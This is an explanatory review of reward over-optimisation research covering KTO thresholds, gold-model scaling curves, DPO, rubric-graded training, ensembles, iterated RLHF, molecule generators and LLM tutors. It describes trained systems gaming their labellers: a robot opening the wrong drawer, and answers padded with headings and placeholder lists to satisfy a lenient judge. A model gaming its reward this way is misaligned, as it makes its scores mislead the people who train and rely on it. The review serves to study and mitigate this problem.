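An output gets no extra credit for scoring far above a hard threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, labeller A passes outputs c, d and e. If the generator reproduces them in their existing proportions, average true quality is 0.79, better than best-of-$n$ ever achieves. Further rounds change nothing, because all three outputs always pass. The labels don't favour e, which scores 1.00, over c, which scores 0.80.

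The benefit depends on where the threshold falls. With a threshold of 0.9, labeller A passes only d and e, and average quality drops to 0.36. With a threshold of 0.6, labeller B passes a and c, and average quality is 0.22, lower than at the start. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for unbounded scores. If errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the outputs that pass end up no better than average, because almost all of them passed through error.

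A threshold can also make a mild blind spot worse. If good replies score around 0.95 and a certain kind of bad reply scores around 0.65, training on raw scores favours the good ones. With a threshold of 0.6, both are labelled desirable. If the good replies vary enough in score that some fall below the threshold while all the bad ones pass, the labels favour the bad kind, as in the three-type example.

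Whether a threshold helps with mediocre outputs also depends on the generator. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy constraints such as starting a reply with a verb, two at a time. When each constraint earned half credit, the model sometimes learned only the one it already met more often, while giving credit only for meeting both could teach it both. They also found cases where half credit worked and all-or-nothing credit failed.

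## Experiments in which the true score is known

Researchers use a large reward model, a physics simulator or a strong judge to define the true score, so that they can track it without asking people every time. They then train the generator against a weaker labeller and record both the labeller's score and the true score throughout training.

Researchers call a large reward model the *gold model* when they treat its scores as the true scores. It labels a dataset, and a smaller model learns from those labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the difference in size simulates real training, where even a big reward model has to imitate human judgement that is more complex than itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the researchers also check the smaller model every 50 training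 steps by sampling new outputs from the generator and measuring how often it ranks a pair the same way as the gold model.

### The first fitted curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to written instructions. They trained labellers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each labeller, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

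The gold score rose and then fell, while the labeller's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, and found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the early benefit and $\beta$ measures how fast it wears off, with separate values for each method. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The gain peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

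If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.12 for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, which is far more than anyone could compute in practice.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in the true score. Simple independent random error would only slow the rise, so they attribute the fall mainly to outputs moving away from the labeller's training data.

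Larger labellers did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the labeller's size while $\beta$ shrank, so a larger labeller gave about the same early benefit and a slower decline. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, labellers of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of data.

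Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that labellers with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. Shang and colleagues, however, found that accuracy was a poor guide to robustness across 13 reward models. The two findings may be compatible, since Gao's labellers shared one architecture and learned from one gold model, so they probably made similar kinds of mistake.

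A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between its two scores was also almost the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is only weak evidence that bigger generators don't exploit a labeller faster. The optimisation method mattered more than the generator's size. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

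### DPO, and what follows for KTO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the generator to exploit. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. They measured quality by having GPT-4 choose between each model's summary and the one in the dataset.

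With all three losses, summaries improved and then got worse as the KL divergence grew. When the limit on divergence was loose, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all.

Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted them about as well as Gao's curve. The data therefore support a peak but don't show which of these two formulas is better. The usual training statistics didn't help to find that peak. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's implied rewards ranked preference pairs had little or no correlation with the quality of its summaries.

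Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the loss constrains the generator. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. A generator that splits its output evenly between the first two replies minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that writes only the third.

KTO uses the same log-ratio, so it is unlikely to be immune, but no published experiment appears to have tracked a known true score through KTO training. Rafailov and colleagues cite KTO without testing it, though their example does carry over. If the first two replies each receive one desirable and one undesirable label, with equal weights, each reply adds $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t)$ to the total value. That sum is 1 for every $t$, so the loss is again the same for both generators.

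A trained classifier doesn't give contradictory labels like this, but the support company could have the same problem if every sampled reply to a difficult billing question scores below the threshold. KTO makes those replies less likely, and the lost probability may go to replies the labeller has never scored. Relabelling in rounds would at least let the labeller score them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, tested the method on writing text with positive sentiment, a task where the true reward was known. DPO reached the highest true reward of any method tested while keeping the KL divergence low, and it beat even reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. The preference labels came from the true reward, so there was no weaker labeller whose errors the generator could learn.

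### Success and failure rising together

A falling true score is a useful warning, but one kind of failure can become more common without the true score falling. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The labeller was Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images the probability that the robot completed its instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer had actually moved.

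Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points. RoboReward-8B is a second visual reward model.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures alone. Most failures were feeble attempts with low scores, which raised the overall figure and made Robometer look like a good labeller.

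Both successes and wrong-drawer failures increased because both scored above average. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all trials. This matches the theory of policy gradients, in which outcomes that score above average become more common even if another outcome scores higher. Training turned weak attempts into both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The increase in wrong-drawer failures carried over to a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure.

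A threshold wouldn't have helped, because in a related set of drawer trials Robometer's success probability passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes. A developer who used that cut-off for KTO would mark these failures desirable more often than the successes, the same condition under which the misread type took over in the three-type example. Luo and colleagues also saw the classic decline in a simpler set-up, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the robot's movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

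Because the explanation depends only on scores before training, a developer can run a test in advance. The developer sorts the starting generator's outputs by type of failure and compares each type's average score with the average of the outputs it could replace. On a second task, stacking a cube on a block, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. The rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The rule held in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. The test needed between 120 and 512 labelled trials, compared with 5,040 trials for a single training run. However, the developer must know which type of failure to look for.

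When the test flags a labeller, the developer can try to remove the reason for the high score. Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer, so moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. This method needs a simulator but no labels. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

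They also trained the robot against a small outcome classifier, a logistic model fitted to 384 trials, 91 of them successful. Of the labellers in these experiments, it most resembles the support company's. In runs that started from a different version of the robot's controller, training on the classifier's scores raised success by 15.8 points and lowered wrong-drawer failures by 1.2 points, while training on Robometer's scores raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. The classifier gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12.

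So a simple outcome classifier can be a good training signal. This one probably worked because its training data included the kinds of failure that optimisation produces. Three-quarters of its examples came from controllers under development, including some that the researchers had already trained against a learned reward. The support company's old tickets contain no examples of failures produced by optimisation.

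### Answers graded against a checklist

For tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted share of criteria met is the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B this way with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested it on separate questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, grade the same answers.

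On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The decline was steeper on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

By step 600 the judges disagreed on 44% of the medical criteria, and in nearly all of those cases the training judge gave the more favourable grade. The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" on any question. On science, every late answer ran to the length limit. These visible changes make it more likely that the answers had really got worse, rather than that the stronger judge was only penalising their style.

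### Stopping early and limiting the KL divergence

A developer who can find the peak can keep the version of the generator saved there. This requires no extra training, but finding the peak requires true scores, and small declines are hard to detect. Suppose the support company sends customers 1,000 replies from each of two saved versions, and the solved rate falls from 85% to 82%. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.7 points, so the company couldn't be confident that the later version was worse.

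Once the developer has chosen the strength of a KL penalty, applying it requires no true scores. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training sooner. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the labeller's score was higher with it. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

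Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that a penalty alone prevented the decline only at a strength of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures grew with the KL divergence from the first checkpoint on. A tighter limit on divergence would have slowed their growth but not improved the trade-off, because there was no initial range in which divergence was safe.

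The form of the penalty may matter too. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) compares DPO with a variant that adds a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large increases in an output's probability more severely than the KL penalty. In a small constructed example with a mistaken reward estimate, DPO put much more probability on the bad action than the variant did, across a wide range of penalty strengths. The example shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

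### Groups of labellers

When one labeller overrates an output, others may disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five labellers on the same data with different random starting points, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score is safe as long as at least one labeller doesn't overrate the output.

The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to supply the true scores, and in some runs 25% of its labels were reversed to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-$n$ sampling, groups of labellers improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single labeller. Taking the group's lowest score or penalising disagreement within the group prevented any decline in the gold score up to 12,500 samples, but plain averaging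 did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, groups reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single labeller needed a penalty twenty times as large.

Using a group of five requires training five labellers and computing five scores for every output. Developers can't save much computation by training each labeller less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a group whose members had made only one pass through the data didn't prevent the decline, and that at least three passes were necessary.

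Other researchers have had less success with groups. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested the lowest-score rule on a similar task with a different gold model, and the gold score still declined. The score kept improving only with the paper's own method, which discourages text unlike the labeller's training data. The researchers had less reason to tune the lowest-score rule because they were testing a rival to it, but the result does suggest that groups don't always prevent this decline.

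For yes-or-no labels, the lowest-score rule means calling a reply desirable only if every labeller passes it. Suppose each of five labellers passes a certain bad reply 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five pass it only 0.2% of the time, but if they share a blind spot, all five may pass it nearly every time one does. The rule also rejects some good replies. If each labeller independently passes a good reply 90% of the time, all five pass it only 59% of the time. Coste and colleagues varied only the random starting point and the order of the data, so their labellers could still share any blind spot that came from the data.

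How much any of these methods can help also depends on the labeller. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reward models that agree with a gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs. Noise limits every method when the labeller is very weak, and there is little left to correct when it nearly matches the gold model.

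### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion therefore raises the score only on some steps, while a better answer tends to score well whichever criteria remain. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

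The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, first at their peak and then averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria hidden | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria reduced the decline and left the peaks almost unchanged. On science, even the best late average is 10 points below the peak of ordinary training, so a developer who could identify that peak would do better by stopping there. The method is most useful to developers who can't identify the peak. Hiding too many criteria can remove the benefit, as hiding about 60% of the medical criteria gave a late average of 27.7, slightly worse than hiding none.

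Rubrics often state one requirement several times. If three criteria state it and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and hid each group as a unit, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 0.8 points on medicine and 1.5 on science.

Some of these gains may be chance, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated runs only for the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. With half of the criteria hidden, it averaged 26.2 late in training in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training, so the largest medical gain did not appear in the second run. The science gain at 8 billion parameters is more convincing because it is more than twice the difference between those two runs and appears with both 30% and 50% of the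 criteria hidden.

An outcome classifier gives a single number, so the support company would have nothing to hide unless it first divided "solved" into separate checks.

### Retraining the labeller

Relabelling in rounds does not correct the labeller's errors. To correct them, developers have to get true scores for some of the new outputs and train the labeller on those scores.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a freshly trained labeller in each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

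$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

which is $\beta d \log k$ more than a single round would give. Taken literally, the formula also says that $k$ rounds can reach a peak $k$ times as high, because each round starts a new curve at its steepest point. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when the rounds became too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the experiment with four rounds. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled new pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller labeller learned from them. The decline became smaller from round to round and the gold score rose, but for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every version. The formula, which predicts steady gains, is therefore too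 optimistic, at least for models this small.

Training the labeller on the data from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample. Each round therefore processes more data than the last. With equal batches, four rounds process ten batches in total, compared with four if the labeller sees only new data. Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the generator from its original version each round, because generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A developer who improves the labeller should therefore be willing to discard the generator trained on the old one.

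The support company's hardest task is getting true labels for new outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method meant to update the labeller without them. R2M gives the labeller access to the generator's hidden states, the internal numbers that the generator computes while processing a reply. After each training step, R2M uses the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt as a preference pair to update a small part of the labeller. The rest stays frozen, so R2M adds little computation.

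R2M raised the share of answers that a language-model judge preferred to a baseline's from 26.0% to 31.2% for one generator and from 30.2% to 38.2% for another. On summaries of Reddit posts, the share rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The labeller's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% and 78.6%. Connecting the hidden states without the updates lowered accuracy to about 69%.

These are good results, but Huang and colleagues didn't track a gold score during training, so they don't show whether R2M delays the decline or just gives a better start. R2M also may not fix a blind spot, because the labeller's own ranking decides which reply counts as better. If a confident but wrong reply scores highest, the update strengthens the labeller's preference for it. A simpler version, which updated the final scoring layer from the labeller's own scores without the hidden states, cut the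 summary result from 75.3% to 66.9%. Hidden states may carry useful new information, but they can't show whether a customer's problem went away.

### Errors in the standard itself

A gold model is also a trained model. If it shares a blind spot with the labeller, the resulting failures will count as improvements. In the three-type example, if the gold model had misjudged the third type, the measured share of good outputs would have risen from 31% to nearly 100% over twenty rounds, while the real share fell from 30% to 26%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. Such an experiment can therefore miss over-optimisation or place the peak too late.

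Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve without changing its shape. But a judge that becomes harsher as the generator's style changes could also make scores fall when the outputs had not got worse. The same could be true of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries. The drawer experiments are more reliable, because the simulator measured how far each drawer had moved and the physical robot reproduced the result. Even there, the researchers had to decide in advance to count openings of the wrong drawer.

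Gao's labellers also had better training data than the support company's. They learned from the starting generator's own replies, with labels that followed the gold model exactly, while the company's learned from human agents' replies and imperfect ticket records. The company can expect a peak based on the fitted curves, but it can't use their coefficients to work out where its own peak will be.

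## Experiments that check the labeller against a second classifier

For many outcomes, no gold model or simulator can supply true scores. A chemist has to make and test a new molecule to learn whether it works, and somebody has to give a tutor's hint to a student to learn whether it helps. Researchers who have only past outcomes can split them and train a separate classifier on each part. One classifier, the labeller, guides the generator, while one or more others (the *controls*) have no influence on the generator's training. If the controls' scores rise along with the labeller's, the generator has probably learned something that holds beyond one classifier. If they lag behind, the generator may be exploiting the labeller's errors. Drug designers have argued about how much such a lag proves.

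### Three classifiers for each protein

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein and changing what it does. Laboratories test molecules against a protein and record which ones are active, meaning that they have an effect at a low enough concentration. A classifier trained on these records can estimate the probability that an untested molecule is active from its structure alone.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, used public test results for three proteins. EGFR is a target of cancer drugs, JAK2 helps control the production of blood cells, and DRD2 is a receptor for dopamine. The datasets were small:

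| Protein | Molecules | Active | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 842 | 40 | 4.8% |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 | 21.0% |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 | 7.0% |

For each protein, they split the molecules at random into two halves with the same share of actives, and trained three classifiers:

- the labeller, on the first half;
- a same-data control, also on the first half but with a different random seed;
- an other-half control, on the second half.

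Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that voted "active". Three kinds of generator, each run ten times, then searched for molecules that the labeller scored highly. One of them, a neural network that writes molecules as strings of characters, was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own best-scoring molecules, much as the support company's generator would be.

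The labeller's score kept rising, while the controls' scores levelled off far lower and sometimes fell. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, the gap between the labeller's score and the control's was larger for the control trained on the other half of the data. The other control was trained on the same molecules as the labeller, so its gap must come from the random choices made in building each forest. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one classifier and one half of the data. They recommended stopping optimisation when the control scores stop rising.

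### Disagreement that was there from the start

That conclusion depends on the three classifiers agreeing about ordinary molecules with high scores. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, tested whether they do. They held out a tenth of each dataset from all classifier training and divided the rest as before. Few of the held-out molecules had high scores, so they enlarged the set tenfold with close variants, made by swapping the groups of atoms attached to a ring. Nobody had tested the variants in a laboratory, but the comparison needed only the classifiers' scores.

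The two classifiers gave different scores before any generator had run. The average difference between the labeller's score and the other-half control's score grew with the labeller's score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules in all three datasets. For EGFR, the top molecules already in the dataset scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the labeller and under 0.2 with the control. A generator that found more molecules like these would produce a large gap without exploiting anything new.

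The small number of actives probably explains much of this. Half of the EGFR data contains only about 20 active molecules, so a new molecule may closely resemble an active one in the first half and none in the second. Selecting for a high labeller score favours molecules that resemble the labeller's training examples. Renz and colleagues noticed that generated molecules were more similar to the first half and took this as a sign of exploitation, but Langevin and colleagues found the same tendency among top-scoring untouched molecules for EGFR and DRD2. With so few actives, a low control score is also weak evidence that a molecule is inactive. The control's training data may contain nothing like it, and a score of 0.2 would still be four times the base rate for EGFR.

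Langevin and colleagues tested whether generation had added any disagreement. For each generated molecule, they drew control scores from untouched molecules with similar labeller scores. This gave a range that should contain 95% of control scores if generation had changed nothing else. The controls' actual averages never fell below that range.

This test is lenient because it compares averages over many molecules with a range for individual molecules, and averages vary much less. Suppose untouched molecules with a certain labeller score have control scores averaging 0.20, with 95% of them between 0.02 and 0.45. Generated molecules averaging 0.05 would pass, although chance would almost never move the average of a hundred molecules that far. Also, once a generator's scores exceed those of the untouched molecules, which stopped at about 0.6 for EGFR, there is little to compare them with. The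 result therefore shows only that the original disagreement could explain the gap. Langevin and colleagues say in one passage that they "cannot rule out" this explanation, but elsewhere they treat it as established.

### Tests in which the classifiers agreed

Langevin and colleagues also built two tests in which the classifiers agreed on untouched molecules. For the first, which used the enzyme ALDH1, they matched 18 pairs of similar active molecules and 46 pairs of similar inactive ones, then put one molecule from each pair into each half of the data. For the second, they kept the JAK2 data but used 200 trees in each forest instead of 100. They also required each final group in a tree to contain at least three molecules, so that no tree could base a vote on a single example.

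With the same three kinds of generator, the labeller's and controls' scores now stayed close together throughout. This is good evidence that optimisation doesn't always open a large gap, and that ordinary modelling choices can prevent one. However, matching the pairs made the two halves nearly identical, so classifiers trained on them are likely to share more mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence that a molecule is really active. The researchers also started the generators from untouched molecules in the same dataset, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large public database. Some of the improvement may come from starting closer to the labeller's training data.

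Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that generators may still exploit biases, and they found that molecules could be useless even when every classifier scored them highly. For ALDH1, the network that writes molecules as strings repeatedly produced nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur-sulphur bonds, which are very unlike real drugs. They regard this as largely a separate problem from disagreement between classifiers.

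Part of the dispute is about whether the generator or the classifier causes the problem, which matters less to a developer than to the two research teams. If a labeller already overrates the molecules it scores highest, a generator that learns to make more of them will reproduce the error even if it adds none of its own. But the reply by Langevin and colleagues does change the remedy, because in that case better data or a less erratic classifier would help and a different generator wouldn't.

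### What a control cannot detect

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, noted that the two studies had left the field without a consensus, and worked out the statistics. Let $\hat f$ be the labeller, $f^*$ the truth, and $f_\infty$ the classifier that the same training method would produce with unlimited data from the same source. Write $J(f)$ for the average score that $f$ gives to the generator's outputs. The labeller's overestimate is then

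$$J(\hat f) - J(f^*) = \underbrace{J(\hat f) - J(f_\infty)}_{\text{too little data}} + \underbrace{J(f_\infty) - J(f^*)}_{\text{wrong even with unlimited data}}.$$

A control trained on other data from the same source can help reveal only the first part. Suppose the support company trains two classifiers on different halves of its tickets. Both will give high scores to "I've corrected this on our side", so their scores will rise together if the generator starts writing it without fixing anything. The robot experiments had a similar problem, since training on either of two visual reward models made the arm open the wrong drawer more often.

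Kajino and colleagues measured both parts of the labeller's error in a simulation where a predictor trained on public data stood in for the truth. With 128 training molecules, the error that more data couldn't fix was about twice as large as the error from having too little data. The labeller overestimated the potency of the generator's molecules, but they were still more potent than molecules made at random. They averaged 6.8, compared with 5.8 for the random molecules, on a scale where each point means a tenfold increase in potency.

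When data are scarce, a control measures even the first part poorly. The held-back data are used to train another classifier, which makes its own mistakes, whereas in an ordinary accuracy test they supply true outcomes and the developer only has to average the results. Kajino and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the estimate can be of the same order as the bias being estimated, which is $1/N$ for $N$ training examples.

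They recommend bootstrapping, which reduces that error to the order of $1/N^2$. The developer draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and trains a new labeller and generator on it. The original labeller is the control. The developer repeats this many times and subtracts the average overestimate. In their experiments the correction was too small but still useful. It required 20 extra generators, which is practical for a small molecule model but much less so for a large language model.

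### High scores for molecules nobody could easily make

A labeller can also do its task well but not test for something the developer needs. Blaschke, Olivecrona and colleagues (2017), in *Application of generative autoencoder in de novo molecular design*, searched for molecules active against DRD2, using a classifier trained on 7,218 active and 343,204 inactive molecules. That is over 120 times as many actives as Renz and colleagues had for the same protein. They counted a molecule as active if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.5.

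The search drifted towards molecules with rings of more than eight atoms, which are generally hard to make, as had happened in an earlier study. Blaschke and colleagues added a filter that removed every molecule with such a ring, and the search still found others with high scores. Nobody tested whether the large-ring molecules were active, so they aren't evidence that the classifier was wrong about activity. Its training labels recorded only activity, not how hard a molecule was to make. A second classifier trained on the same labels might also have given these molecules high scores, but anyone who looked at the structures could see the problem.

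The 0.5 cut-off had a less visible effect. The search moved through a numerical map on which each point could produce many different molecules, and a point's score was the average probability of only those molecules that passed 0.5. A point that produced one molecule at 0.97 and 99 at 0.10 would therefore beat a point where all 100 scored 0.90. Even among points scoring 0.9 or more, only 19% of attempts produced a molecule that counted as active. That was far more than the 0.1% at random points, but the same classifier supplied both figures and guided the search, so they measure how well the search worked, not how many real drugs it found.

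### A tutor graded by its own labeller

A study of mathematics tutoring is also hard to interpret, mainly because it used the labeller for grading. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues trained a language model to write a tutor's next message so that the student would answer correctly. Their labeller was a language model trained to predict, from the dialogue so far, whether the student's next answer would be right. Its AUC was 0.76, meaning that 76% of the time it scored a randomly chosen case where the student answered correctly higher than a randomly chosen case where the student answered incorrectly.

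For each point in a dialogue, they collected messages from a human tutor and three language models. They scored each message as

$$s = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\, r,$$

where $y$ is the predicted probability of a correct answer and $r$ is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rating covered matters such as accuracy, useful hints and not giving away the answer. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, they built 9,662 preference pairs, leaving out those with a gap of 0.1 or less. Before DPO, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's messages, and this imitation model then served as the reference model. On new dialogues, the results were:

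| Tutor | Predicted correctness | GPT-4o's rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama before DPO | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The rise from 0.47 to 0.65 shows that DPO trained the generator to write messages that the labeller scores highly, including in dialogues outside its training data. Prompting GPT-4o to aim for correct answers achieved much less. But we can't tell from these figures whether students would answer correctly 65% of the time, because the labeller's AUC was measured on the original dialogues, and the trained generator writes differently from the tutors in them. GPT-4o's rating isn't an independent check either, because GPT-4o also helped choose the training pairs.

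Some of the gain is plausibly real, because the trained generator tends to ask for a smaller, more concrete step. In one dialogue, a student was struggling with the profit on strawberries bought by the dozen and sold by the half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, and the labeller gave its message 0.59. The trained model asked "how much is \$50 divided by 2?" and got 0.84. More students would surely get that right, but they might not learn more, since a tutor could raise the rate of correct answers by asking only easy questions.

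Scarlatos and colleagues included the teaching rating partly to discourage such oversimplification, and tested different values of the weight $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 generally increased predicted correctness and lowered the teaching rating. But predicted correctness was no higher at 1 than at 0.75, and the teaching rating was lower at 0 than at 0.25, so a small weight on each goal seemed to help with the other. Values between 0.5 and 0.75 gave most of the gain in predicted correctness while keeping the teaching rating fairly high.

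The only check from outside the training loop was a small human evaluation. Two university students ranked three messages at each of 50 points in ten dialogues by how likely each message was to produce a correct answer. The trained model's average rank was 1.75 (1 is best), compared with 2.12 for human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. The students also rated the trained model's teaching highest.

This favours the trained model, but the two students hardly agreed with each other. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Without ties, that corresponds to ordering a pair of messages the same way about 53% of the time. The labeller's agreement with them was similarly low, at 0.08. Two noisy raters can still prefer the same model on average, and the difference in ranks was statistically significant. However, the 50 cases came from only ten dialogues,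 with five consecutive turns from each, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent cases would.

In the dataset, crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 simulated the students, so even the recorded outcomes didn't come from real students. The researchers acknowledge this as their most significant limitation. They could in principle have used GPT-3.5 to answer the new tutor messages too, which would have tested the labeller directly, though only on simulated students.

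### Comparing automatic graders with people

An independent grader avoids the problem of a labeller grading its own work, but the choice of grader can change the conclusion. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, trained tutors on pairs in which GPT-5 wrote the better reply and GPT-4.1 made a worse version of it. They graded the results with GPT-5 and with LoMTL, a small classifier trained to assess tutors' replies. For GPT-4.1-nano, these are the percentages of replies that fully met each criterion, before and after DPO:

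| Criterion | LoMTL, before | LoMTL, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 83.7 | 84.6 | 47.2 | 34.6 |
| Locates the mistake | 73.8 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 27.5 |
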